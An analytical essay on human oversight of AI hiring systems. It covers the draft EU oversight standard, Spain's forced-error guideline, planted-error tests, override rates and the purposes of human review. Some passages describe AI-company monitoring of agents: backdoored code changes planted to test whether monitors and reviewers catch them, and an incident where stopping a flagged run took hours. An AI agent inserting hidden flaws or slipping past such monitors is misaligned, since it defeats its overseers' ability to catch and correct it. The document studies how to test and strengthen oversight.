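The draft covers both training material for the "designated persons" who oversee the system and support for interpreting its outputs. An AI-generated explanation of a score could count as such support, but the draft's headings don't show whether the provider has to check that the explanation reflects how the model actually produced the score.

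**Intervention.** Four clauses cover the functions through which a person can intervene. In the ordinary sense of the words, they could work like this in hiring:

| Function | What a person could do | How an oversight aid could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Set the score aside and judge the application | The summary repeats the reasons for the score |
| Override | Invite an applicant whom the model would reject | The flagging tool never shows her that applicant |
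| Reverse | Withdraw a rejection that has already gone out | No alert tells her that the rejection was wrong |
| Safe state transition | Stop the model, so that applications wait for a human | Another tool keeps sending rejections based on old scores |

These are probably the easiest clauses to check, since an auditor can try each function. The audit would show that Ana can overrule the model, but not whether she would ever see anything on her screen that gave her a reason to do so.

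The Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. The draft has clauses on "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The software would presumably block any use of a match until both reviewers had checked it, and it might hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second. "Manual" could mean that the reviewers must compare the images without software that marks similar features, or only that they must be human.

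None of the draft's headings mentions AI tools that help the overseer. The draft might cover them in its definitions or in the clauses on alerts and interpretation. If it doesn't, a provider could follow every clause even though the employer's reviewers rely almost entirely on an AI summariser.

### Spain's guideline compared

Employers who don't want to buy a draft can read the free guideline that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published in December 2025. It gives practical examples but isn't binding. AESIA developed it in a pilot programme with companies and plans to update it as the European standards develop.

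Its most distinctive idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it to see whether people notice. In one example, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct dose. An employer could similarly have its system give an excellent applicant a score of only 20.

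AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. Recruiters will therefore often know they are being tested and may be more careful than usual. The data and cases should match those in real use, which is a good reason to include the summariser and the usual time pressure too.

Under the guideline, the system should also record both the action it proposed and the action the human took. The employer could then calculate Ana's override rate, the share of outputs she changes. With planted errors, the records could also show whether she overruled the right outputs. To help people interpret outputs, AESIA suggests counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. If a recruiter sees that an applicant would have scored 52 instead of 31 without the two-year gap, she knows which part of the CV to check.

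AESIA's position on approvals is firmer than the one in the headings of the European draft. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and having a human correct it later, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. This advice is closer to what data protection law requires, and an employer that followed it properly would have less trouble with both laws.

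AESIA sets no limit on the number of cases each reviewer handles, so an employer could have Ana validate all 1,000 applications in two days and claim to follow the recommendation. The European draft does have a clause on overload. An employer would do well to combine the two by having a person decide on each applicant and keeping caseloads small enough to allow time for it.

### Who writes the standard

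CEN and CENELEC drafted the text in a working group of their joint committee on AI. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft the text. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* names three of the experts, Patrick Bezombes, Eva Marečková and Enrico Panai, and lists Bezombes and Panai as convenors. StandICT.eu is an initiative that funds European experts' participation in standards work.

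In January 2025 the European Commission defended the process by pointing to the groups that take part, including the trade union confederation ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and the children's rights group 5Rights. It considered their participation much greater than for other product safety rules.

ETUC seems less impressed. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, it complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part and that influencing the content is difficult. The 34 national bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert in each. It can give a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right has "limited teeth". In hiring, the unions represent people like Ana, who would have to work under the final clause on overload. A software company would benefit from a clause it could satisfy with a warning in the manual.

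Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took its concerns in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group complained that standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

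Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She concluded in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more transparent, and made several suggestions.

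Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether the drafting itself is balanced. Her call for transparency matters here because the oversight standard's effect will depend on details such as whether the automation bias test includes oversight aids. If the drafters considered and rejected a limit on caseloads, there are currently no published minutes that would show outsiders why.

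## How to test whether a reviewer's oversight works

An employer needs to know whether its own recruiters notice wrong scores, whatever the final standard requires. The draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, but the employer's question is broader because the summaries, the flagging tool and the recruiter's workload matter as well as the scoring model.

### Checklists and experiments

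*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* examines the difficulties at each end of the range from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly check whether the recruiter has had training, whether she knows about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. An experiment takes much longer. Testers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure how many faulty outputs the overseers detect, whether they step in when they should, and whether their corrections are right.

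One problem with a checklist is that it can always be extended. It could include the skills a recruiter needs or the longest time she may review without a break, and each item could be more specific. It is also unclear how often to repeat the checks.

Experiments measure whether oversight works, but few small firms employ people who know how to run studies with human participants. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and a model update or a new recruiter may make it outdated. A single study also rarely shows which design works best, so according to the paper, standards may have to rely on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

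As a compromise, the paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. That seems the wrong basis for deciding when to run an experiment. Ana's employer would get a clear result from the checklist, because she has been trained and briefed, she may overrule any score, and the stop button works, but nobody would know whether she catches errors at 37 seconds per application. It makes more sense to use a checklist for authority, training and stop buttons, and an experiment for error detection. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, takes a similar view. It treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

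### Why the override rate proves little

Many employers could calculate their recruiters' override rates from data they already have. Suppose the scoring model makes 1,000 recommendations to interview or reject, and 50 are wrong. Two recruiters, Nina and Paul, each review all 1,000 and override 50. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, which looks ideal because it matches the model's error rate.

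| | Nina | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations changed | 5 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | 90 |

Without any review, 50 decisions would have been wrong. Nina's review leaves 10 wrong decisions and Paul's leaves 90, so Paul's review is worse for the applicants than no review. Reversing 50 recommendations at random would correct 2.5 errors on average, and Paul corrects only slightly more.

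The override rate limits how many errors a recruiter can have corrected. A recruiter who overrides ten recommendations can't have corrected more than ten of the 50 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which presents a framework for software security, points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. An employer who knows roughly how often the model is wrong can therefore detect bad oversight from a low override rate. Because a high rate can't establish that oversight is good, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with a qualitative review of cases.

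*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, which is a fairly easy way to tell Nina and Paul apart. If a colleague rechecked 200 of each recruiter's 950 approvals without seeing the score, she could expect about one error among Nina's and about nine among Paul's. This works only if the colleague is a better judge than Paul and reads the original applications. If she relies on the same AI summaries, she will probably miss many of the same errors.

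### Planting errors

Nobody knows in advance which real scores are wrong, so a planted-error test uses errors the employer introduces on purpose. The employer might take 500 applications whose scores several experienced recruiters consider right, then change 50 of the scores so that each contradicts the applicant's file. A recruiter then reviews all 500 with her usual tools and at her usual pace.

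If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 80 per cent. But 50 is a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 67 to 89 per cent (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). A colleague who catches 35 might be just as good. With 200 planted errors and 160 catches, the interval would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent.

The test also needs the 450 unaltered files, because a recruiter who rejected every score would catch all 50 errors. If Ana wrongly changes nine of the 450, her false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. Psychologists call this signal detection, and Gaube and colleagues analyse the monitoring of AI systems in these terms. They ask whether the overseer had the right information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly. An employer can sort the ten missed errors in the same way. If the AI summary left out the decisive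 fact in seven of them, a better summary would help Ana much more than further training.

The result also depends on where the employer plants the errors. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 80 per cent of wrong decisions and the recruiter caught 70 per cent of those. The employer will measure a catch rate of 70 per cent if it plants errors directly in her queue, but if it plants them among all the applications before the tool runs, it will measure 56 per cent, which is the figure that matters to applicants.

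*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an end-to-end test for AI companies that use agents in their own research. The tester would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI has filtered and summarised the flags. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of human reviewers in this position. Anthropic's trial with planted commands tested users who approve prompts, not people who review flagged transcripts.

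Other industries have done this for years. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and American clinical laboratories have to process test samples without being told the correct results. Spain's guideline rules out forced errors in live use because they could harm a real person. An employer could reduce that risk by inventing the applicants as well as the errors, as long as it removes the fictitious applicants before filling any interview slots.

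Oversight also includes stopping the problem, so a test that measures only detection can miss a slow response. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to measure the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

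### The recruiter alone, the aid alone, and both together

A detection rate of 80 per cent with an oversight aid doesn't show whether the aid helped. To find out, the employer has to score the recruiter alone, the aid alone and the two together on the same files. The employer should assign recruiters at random to work with or without the aid, because a recruiter who has already judged a file can't judge it afresh. As in the research on over-reliance, it should also score the files on which the aid was right separately from those on which it was wrong.

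Suppose an AI checker marks each of 500 scores as right or wrong, and its verdict is mistaken for 100 of them. These results are invented, but the pattern is common:

| Correct judgements | Checker right (400 files) | Checker wrong (100 files) | All 500 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 300 (75%) | 60 (60%) | 360 (72%) |
| Checker alone | 400 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 400 (80%) |
| Both together | 384 (96%) | 25 (25%) | 409 (82%) |

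The combination has the best result in the last column, but the middle column shows that recruiters with the checker caught fewer than half as many of its mistakes as recruiters without it. They corrected 25 of its errors and added 16 of their own, a net gain of nine files.

Even that gain might disappear in real work. A useful test contains many cases in which the aid is wrong, since otherwise there would be too few to measure. If the checker is wrong about only 5 per cent of real files, and the recruiters behave as they did in the test, then:

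both together: 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.925

checker alone: 0.95

The recruiters would now make the results slightly worse. In practice, they would probably overrule a more reliable aid less often, so they would make fewer mistakes but also catch fewer of its errors. The employer should therefore weight its results by how often the aid is wrong in real use, and treat the weighted total as a rough estimate.

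The test an employer should use depends on the human's role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. If the recruiter only has to take over when the system fails, her score without the aid matters most. If she has to detect errors, the employer should look at how she and the aid performed together when the aid was wrong. The most demanding standard, synergy, requires the pair to outperform both the recruiter alone and the aid alone. An employer should choose its standard before seeing the results, because almost any set of results will look good by one of the three.

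Testing the AI aid alone can also reveal which errors to plant for the human. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate if the systems' findings were combined. But if AI checkers tend to miss omissions, an employer most needs a human to catch them, so its test should include plenty, such as a summary that leaves out the applicant's certificate.

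### What these tests miss

Testing reviewers with planted errors requires a right answer, which many hiring decisions lack. Judging whether a decision was fair is no easier, because fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. For such decisions, the employer could adapt the coin-flip trial by showing the same application to some recruiters with a score of 31 and to others with a score of 62. If recruiters who see the higher score invite the applicant far more often, the score is driving their decisions.

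People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think planted-flaw tests probably overstate real detection. A recruiter who knows that one file in ten contains a planted error will look for it. It helps to leave tests unannounced and to change the planted errors regularly, before recruiters learn to recognize them. Asking recruiters how well they are doing can't replace testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while they missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

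A test needs many planted errors to show that a reviewer rarely misses one. If a recruiter catches all 50 planted errors, the employer can be 95 per cent confident only that she misses fewer than about 6 per cent of such errors. She would have to catch about 300 in a row to show, with the same confidence, that she misses fewer than 1 per cent. These figures cover only the kinds of error that the employer thought to plant. Real work may also contain only one serious error in several thousand files, and an afternoon's test can't reproduce the boredom of looking for it.

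A short test may miss a loss of motivation too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Their task ended after 20 minutes, but a recruiter might do similar work for years. Much of the research has the same weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and describes a disconnect between research and practice.

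Finally, reviewers' skills can fade between tests, and a good tool may hide the decline. If Ana's assisted detection rate stays at 80 per cent for two years, her own ability may be unchanged, or it may have declined while the tool improved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided, and scheduling regular unaided practice. Without the unaided test, an employer won't learn how much skill its recruiters have lost until the tool fails.

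### READY: qualifying the human and the AI together

Even a reliable detection rate doesn't show whether the whole process is good enough to use. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by people at the AI company Scale AI, proposes a method for deciding this, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. READY therefore doesn't assume that review helps. An organisation has to measure how often its reviewers get a case right, or state what it assumes.

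The version they tested uses confidence-based routing, so a human reviews only the cases on which the AI agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold. The reliability of the whole process is then:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The organisation uses half of its test cases to find the threshold that meets its reliability target with the least human review. It then tests that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. The process qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the target.

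Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to qualify at a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives roughly:

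0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

The reviewers' 90 per cent success rate is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest success rate at which each process would still qualify. It is 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5, 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 89 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. The GPT-5.6-Luna process would therefore fail if the reviewers were even slightly worse than assumed. With GLM-5.2, even perfect reviewers would not have been enough, because they would have seen only 10.9 per cent of the cases.

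Ninety per cent may well be optimistic, because the cases that reach a human are the ones the AI is least confident about, and these are often hard for people too. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people judged only 71.3 per cent of the low-confidence sentences correctly. That was a different task, but if clinicians did no better, only three of the 16 systems would still qualify.

READY's main lesson for an employer is to measure *h* on the files that will reach the recruiter, with the summaries and time limits she will have. But qualifying would not satisfy data protection law, since about 70 per cent of Sonnet 5's cases would go through without human review.

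### Why a claimed human fallback is hard to verify

Testing oversight is harder for an outsider than for the employer. Suppose the employer pays an agency to screen applicants with AI, and the agency promises that skilled recruiters oversee the system. As long as the AI is right, the results look the same whether those recruiters are excellent or can no longer assess a CV. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) builds a formal model of this problem, in which the ability to take over is invisible in the output and decays when the system is good. Regulators mostly see procedure, such as who was assigned and what training they had.

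Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that an agency can make its promise credible only by agreeing to pay if the work fails. If the client can prove a failure only some of the time, the payment has to be larger than the loss:

payment ≥ value of the work ÷ probability of proving a failure

If the work is worth €10,000 and the chance of proof is 50 per cent, the agency would have to promise to pay at least €20,000. If the client checks the work with an AI tool built on the same underlying model as the agency's, the tool may miss the same errors. The chance of proof might then fall to 40 per cent, and the payment would have to rise to €25,000. The agency must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. In the model, if a court enforces only compensation for the actual loss, the promise is worthless as a signal because a weak agency could make it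 too.

Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as a reason to enforce a larger payment, and the model's figures are calibrated, not estimated from data. The model also leaves little room for testing. A client could insist on planting errors in the agency's work and on seeing how well its recruiters perform without AI. These tests would reveal at least part of what Bauer treats as invisible, but only for the day they were run.

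### Records a deployer would need to keep

Most of these calculations are impossible afterwards unless the deployer has kept the right data. The logs that the AI Act requires may include little about the reviewer or her other tools. An employer that wants to show that its oversight works would need roughly the following:

| Record | What the employer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the scoring model and of every oversight aid | Which set-up a test result applies to |
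| The score, summary and alerts as the recruiter saw them, in order | Whether she had the information she needed |
| Her own judgement before she saw the aid's verdict, where she recorded one | How often the aid changed her mind |
| Original documents opened, and time spent | Whether she could have checked the aid |
| Her final decision, with reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding | What to examine in a review of individual cases |
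| Blind rechecks of approved and unflagged files | Errors that she or the flagging tool missed |
| Planted errors caught and missed, and false alarms, with and without the aid | Detection rates, and whether skills are fading |
| Errors that came to light later, and how long this took | Whether the tests resemble real work |
| Times of each alert, review and intervention | Whether she can act fast enough |

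*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for AI companies' research. For each output in a sample, a company would note whether a human reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects emerged later. Without the note on AI help, nobody could compare assisted with unassisted reviews.

Under READY, a material change to the agent or its tools requires a new test. An employer should also retest when the reviewer's tools or workload change, for example if it replaces the summariser or doubles the number of files per day. It should keep test results for longer than the six months the AI Act requires for logs, since a slow decline in skill may take years to show. Results from tests with invented applicants are easier to keep because they contain no real applicant's personal data, but they do contain data about Ana and her colleagues, who may reasonably worry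 that the employer will use it to rank staff.

Someone also has to act on the figures. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public bodies can make sure that AI systems work, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For example, the employer could decide in advance to cut caseloads if recruiters catch fewer than 70 per cent of planted errors.

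## Does the purpose of the law require the judgement to be the human's own?

Suppose the employer runs such tests and gets a clear result. Ana, who uses AI summaries and a checking tool, corrects 70 of every 100 wrong scores. Ruth, who reads every file but has no checking tool, corrects 60. The employer wants to conclude that Ana's review satisfies the law at least as well as Ruth's. An applicant whom Ana wrongly rejected might object that nobody read her application. Better figures won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what the human reviewer is there to do.

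### The case for accepting assisted review

The employer's argument is roughly that the laws let reviewers use tools, that professionals already rely on instruments they can't check, and that reviewers can catch more errors with AI help than without it. On this view, a rule against such help would protect people less, which can't be the purpose of a protective law.

The laws allow reviewers to use tools. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interface tools, and California's privacy rules set no limit on AI help. But this permission doesn't mean that a tool's work counts as the reviewer's own. A driving examiner lets a candidate wear glasses, but would stop the test if a passenger took the wheel. California also requires the reviewer to analyse the other relevant information, so a tool may help her with that but can't do it for her.

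Using AI can be compared to using an instrument. A doctor who orders a blood test can't check the machine that measures the patient's potassium, yet the diagnosis is still considered hers. But she chose what to measure, and the machine measures only that. Laboratory staff also regularly check the machine with samples whose values are known, and the doctor can order another test if the result doesn't fit the patient.

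Ana's summariser differs on nearly every point. It selects which facts about an applicant she sees, and her employer may never have measured how often it omits an important one. The comparison fits the assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles much better, because that tool searched for listed items and quoted the page. The comparison therefore supports narrow, tested aids more than it supports free-form summaries.

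Whether assisted reviewers catch more errors depends on the aid. The law students in the debt study caught more with assistance, but clinicians did worse in a 2021 experiment cited by the European Union's data protection supervisor. The 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their accuracy fell significantly when they saw a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation.

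Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer in *Humanwashing*, a position paper, that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. They draw this gloomier conclusion from the meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations showed losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to lose where the AI was better than the human and to gain where it wasn't.

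That inference is hasty because the studies compared each pair with its stronger member. Suppose the AI alone judges 90 per cent of files correctly, a recruiter alone 70 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. The pair is five points worse than the AI but 15 points better than the recruiter. If the law requires a human, the employer can't use the AI alone, so the comparison with the unaided recruiter matters more.

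The conclusion that refusing help would protect people less also assumes a fixed workload. Ana's employer gave her two days for 1,000 applications, but it could pay for Ruth's two weeks instead. The argument is stronger for a court that has four minutes per case and no money for more staff. Even there, the law could require AI help to lead the reviewer to the original documents, rather than ban it or accept all of it.

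I think the argument does succeed against the view that AI help disqualifies a review.

If tests show that an aid helps real reviewers catch more errors, using it shouldn't count against them. But this argument assumes that protection means catching errors, and most objections are about something else.

### When the reviewer passes on the aid's judgement

A reviewer who can't check an AI tool's work may pass on its judgement under her own name. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from the educational nonprofit DG Humana, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. The tool gives a one-line reason beside each name, and the clerk may move anyone up or down. She has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and can't see what the ranking left out or how the tool produced its reasons. DG Humana suggests that she may be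 "witnessing" the process instead of overseeing it.

Real reviewers can come close to this. The EU supervisor cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have agreed because the algorithm was usually right, so the figure alone doesn't show deference.

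Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the supervisor proposes "a presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and design its safeguards to match. This is design advice, since the briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation. Ana's employer could follow it by asking what would still protect applicants if she agreed with every score.

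The employer could reply that sensible people often trust sources they can't check case by case. If tests show that the summariser omits a decisive fact in only one file in 200, Ana has good reason to rely on it. Her trust is then reasonable, but the judgement about each applicant still isn't hers. She can't tell which summary is missing a decisive fact, and the accuracy of the other 199 doesn't help the applicant concerned. This objection is much weaker against a reviewer who follows a link from the summary to the original passage, because she can then disagree with the summariser about that applicant.

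### Who oversees the aid

If a human must check the scoring model because AI makes mistakes, somebody should presumably check the summariser too. If that person uses another AI tool, the same problem arises. One person can oversee several systems, but each additional tool takes time and skill to check.

The chain can end wherever a person compares an aid's output with the original material. A colleague of Ana's could compare 50 of the 1,000 summaries with the full applications in a little over four hours, at five minutes each. If she found no serious omissions, the employer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of the summaries had one. That is decent evidence about the summariser, but dozens of applicants could still have summaries that left out something important.

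She should also do this before any rejections go out. The supervisor's briefing warns that sampling normally happens after decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have occurred.

### The person who takes the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish described human operators as "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system, in Elish's words, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it.

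The EU supervisor's briefing describes conditions in Poland's job centres that could produce this result. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser blamed for a wrong category would have been the person least able to fix the process.

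Oversight aids can make this worse by creating a record against the reviewer. If a tool shows Ana one real alert among 99 false ones, the log will prove that she received a warning. The supervisor gives a similar example of a controller who misses a critical alert. Investigators should ask why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts, rather than why the controller didn't stop the failure.

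European law mostly puts the duties on organisations. Under the GDPR, the employer answers for its use of applicants' data, and the AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers. A good aid may also give the recruiter more real control than she had before. But the employer can still discipline her, and professionals such as doctors may face liability of their own.

Corrêa and colleagues call the people appointed to oversee a system "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They criticise the AI Act for emphasising technical measures without explicitly requiring organisational ones, and argue that deployers should identify and test oversight tasks before assigning them. Under that approach, Ana's employer would have to find out whether anyone can review a file properly in under a minute before holding her responsible for doing so.

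### Reassurance without evidence

A human reviewer can also make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human as a safeguard. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

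One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis*, decided by Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016. A judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, when sentencing Eric Loomis. The company kept its method secret, so neither the judge nor Loomis could see how the tool had weighed the factors. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, provided they were warned of the scores' limits and did not treat the scores as decisive. It therefore relied on judges' discretion in using a tool whose workings they couldn't examine.

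Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe because a human is "in the loop". They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. They also point out that the GDPR gives an organisation an awkward incentive to add a human, because doing so may exempt it from the rules on solely automated decisions. They overstate what people lose, because the general right to see one's own data applies either way. But an applicant could lose the specific right to contest the decision and get only a review that does nothing for her.

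One good reply to this objection is that courts can check whether the reassurance is justified, as the Amsterdam court did when it found Uber's human review largely symbolic. Another is that weak review may be better than none. In Michigan's fraud system, human-reviewed findings were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, though the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways.

Green accepts that algorithms' advice can make human judgements more accurate, and he discusses having people judge a case before they see the algorithm's answer. His criticism applies most strongly to untested oversight. In a 2025 *Financial Times* article, summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he said that one reason oversight fails is that reviewers have many cases and tight schedules. An employer can give applicants evidence of how well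 its oversight works by publishing how many planted errors its assisted reviewers catch at their normal pace, which is more than it gives them by saying only that "a human makes every decision".

### What each purpose demands

Corrêa and colleagues distinguish three ways human oversight could make AI decisions fairer. A person might correct errors and discrimination, make it possible to hold someone accountable, or respond to an individual's circumstances. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports each. The distinction also explains why people can disagree about whether the same assisted review is good enough.

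**Accuracy and non-discrimination.** If the purpose is to prevent wrong decisions, it hardly matters whether the recruiter or her tool noticed the error. Ana's 70 corrections are better than Ruth's 60, and the AI help counts in Ana's favour. This purpose is close to Article 14's aim of reducing risks. Corrêa and colleagues note that the EU's earlier ethics guidelines linked human oversight to autonomy, whereas the Act does not explicitly give it that purpose.

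Even here, the total number of errors doesn't show whether a review is fair. If most of the 30 errors that Ana leaves affect applicants with foreign degrees, while Ruth's 40 are spread evenly, Ruth's review could be less accurate but fairer. The employer also can't assume that a human will favour the fairer result. The EU supervisor describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, covering hiring and lending. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A tool that reveals a six-point penalty for foreign degrees will therefore help applicants only if the employer wants to remove the penalty.

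**Accountability** requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its effects. Corrêa and colleagues explain that legal liability exists to compensate victims and deter harm. An applicant who asks why she was rejected is asking about her own case, so citing the employer's average accuracy wouldn't answer her question. Ruth can answer it from the file. Ana can repeat the summary, but she can't say whether the missing certificate would have changed her mind, because she never knew about it.

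But accountability doesn't strictly require the judgement to be Ana's own. Her employer could reconstruct what the tools did, explain the decision, compensate the applicant and change the process. The employer is also a better target for deterrence than Ana, because it chose the summariser and the workload. Tools that keep good records might even make accountability easier. Accountability would fail if the employer blamed Ana, Ana blamed the summary, and nobody could explain the omission.

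One purpose of human oversight is **individual consideration**, which Corrêa and colleagues call empathy. In one of their examples, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student is caring for siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline or change the form of assessment, while a system that applies fixed standards would penalise the student. A similar case in hiring is an applicant whose cover letter explains that illness caused the gap in her CV.

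We can understand what that applicant is owed in two ways. On one view, somebody or something must make sure that her illness affects the decision in the right way. A good aid could help by putting the sentence from her letter at the top of Ana's screen, and might catch that sentence more reliably than a tired recruiter reading 1,000 letters. On the other view, she is owed the attention of another person who considers her situation and could make an exception. A better summariser cannot supply that attention, although a tool that handled routine work could give Ana more time for it.

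Corrêa and colleagues mostly defend empathy as a way to reach fairer outcomes, which fits the first view. But they also argue that people may choose to keep humans involved even if automated oversight becomes technically feasible everywhere, a choice they call normative and political. That position makes most sense if human involvement has value beyond preventing errors. Human attention is uneven, and a recruiter may sympathise most with applicants who resemble her. This is a good reason to check her decisions for bias, but the applicant may still have a claim to her attention.

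Whichever view is right, individual consideration takes time, and Corrêa and colleagues regret that the AI Act does not require overseers to have enough. Data protection law comes closer than the Act to securing individual consideration, because it lets people express their view and contest certain automated decisions. Those rights would be of little use if the reviewer read only an AI summary of the applicant's explanation.

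### Moving oversight to the institution

Green proposes regulating government algorithms mainly through institutional oversight instead of human oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it were approved.

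Suppose a public job centre wants to use a scoring model, with AI summaries for its staff. Under Green's proposal, it would need evidence that advisers catch wrong scores when they work from those summaries at the pace the centre intends. Promising that an adviser will check every score wouldn't be enough to answer concerns about the model. If advisers don't catch the wrong scores, the centre would have to change the process or give up the model. This moves the burden of proof to the agency before anyone is harmed, and makes it harder to blame an adviser later for failing at a task that nobody had shown was feasible.

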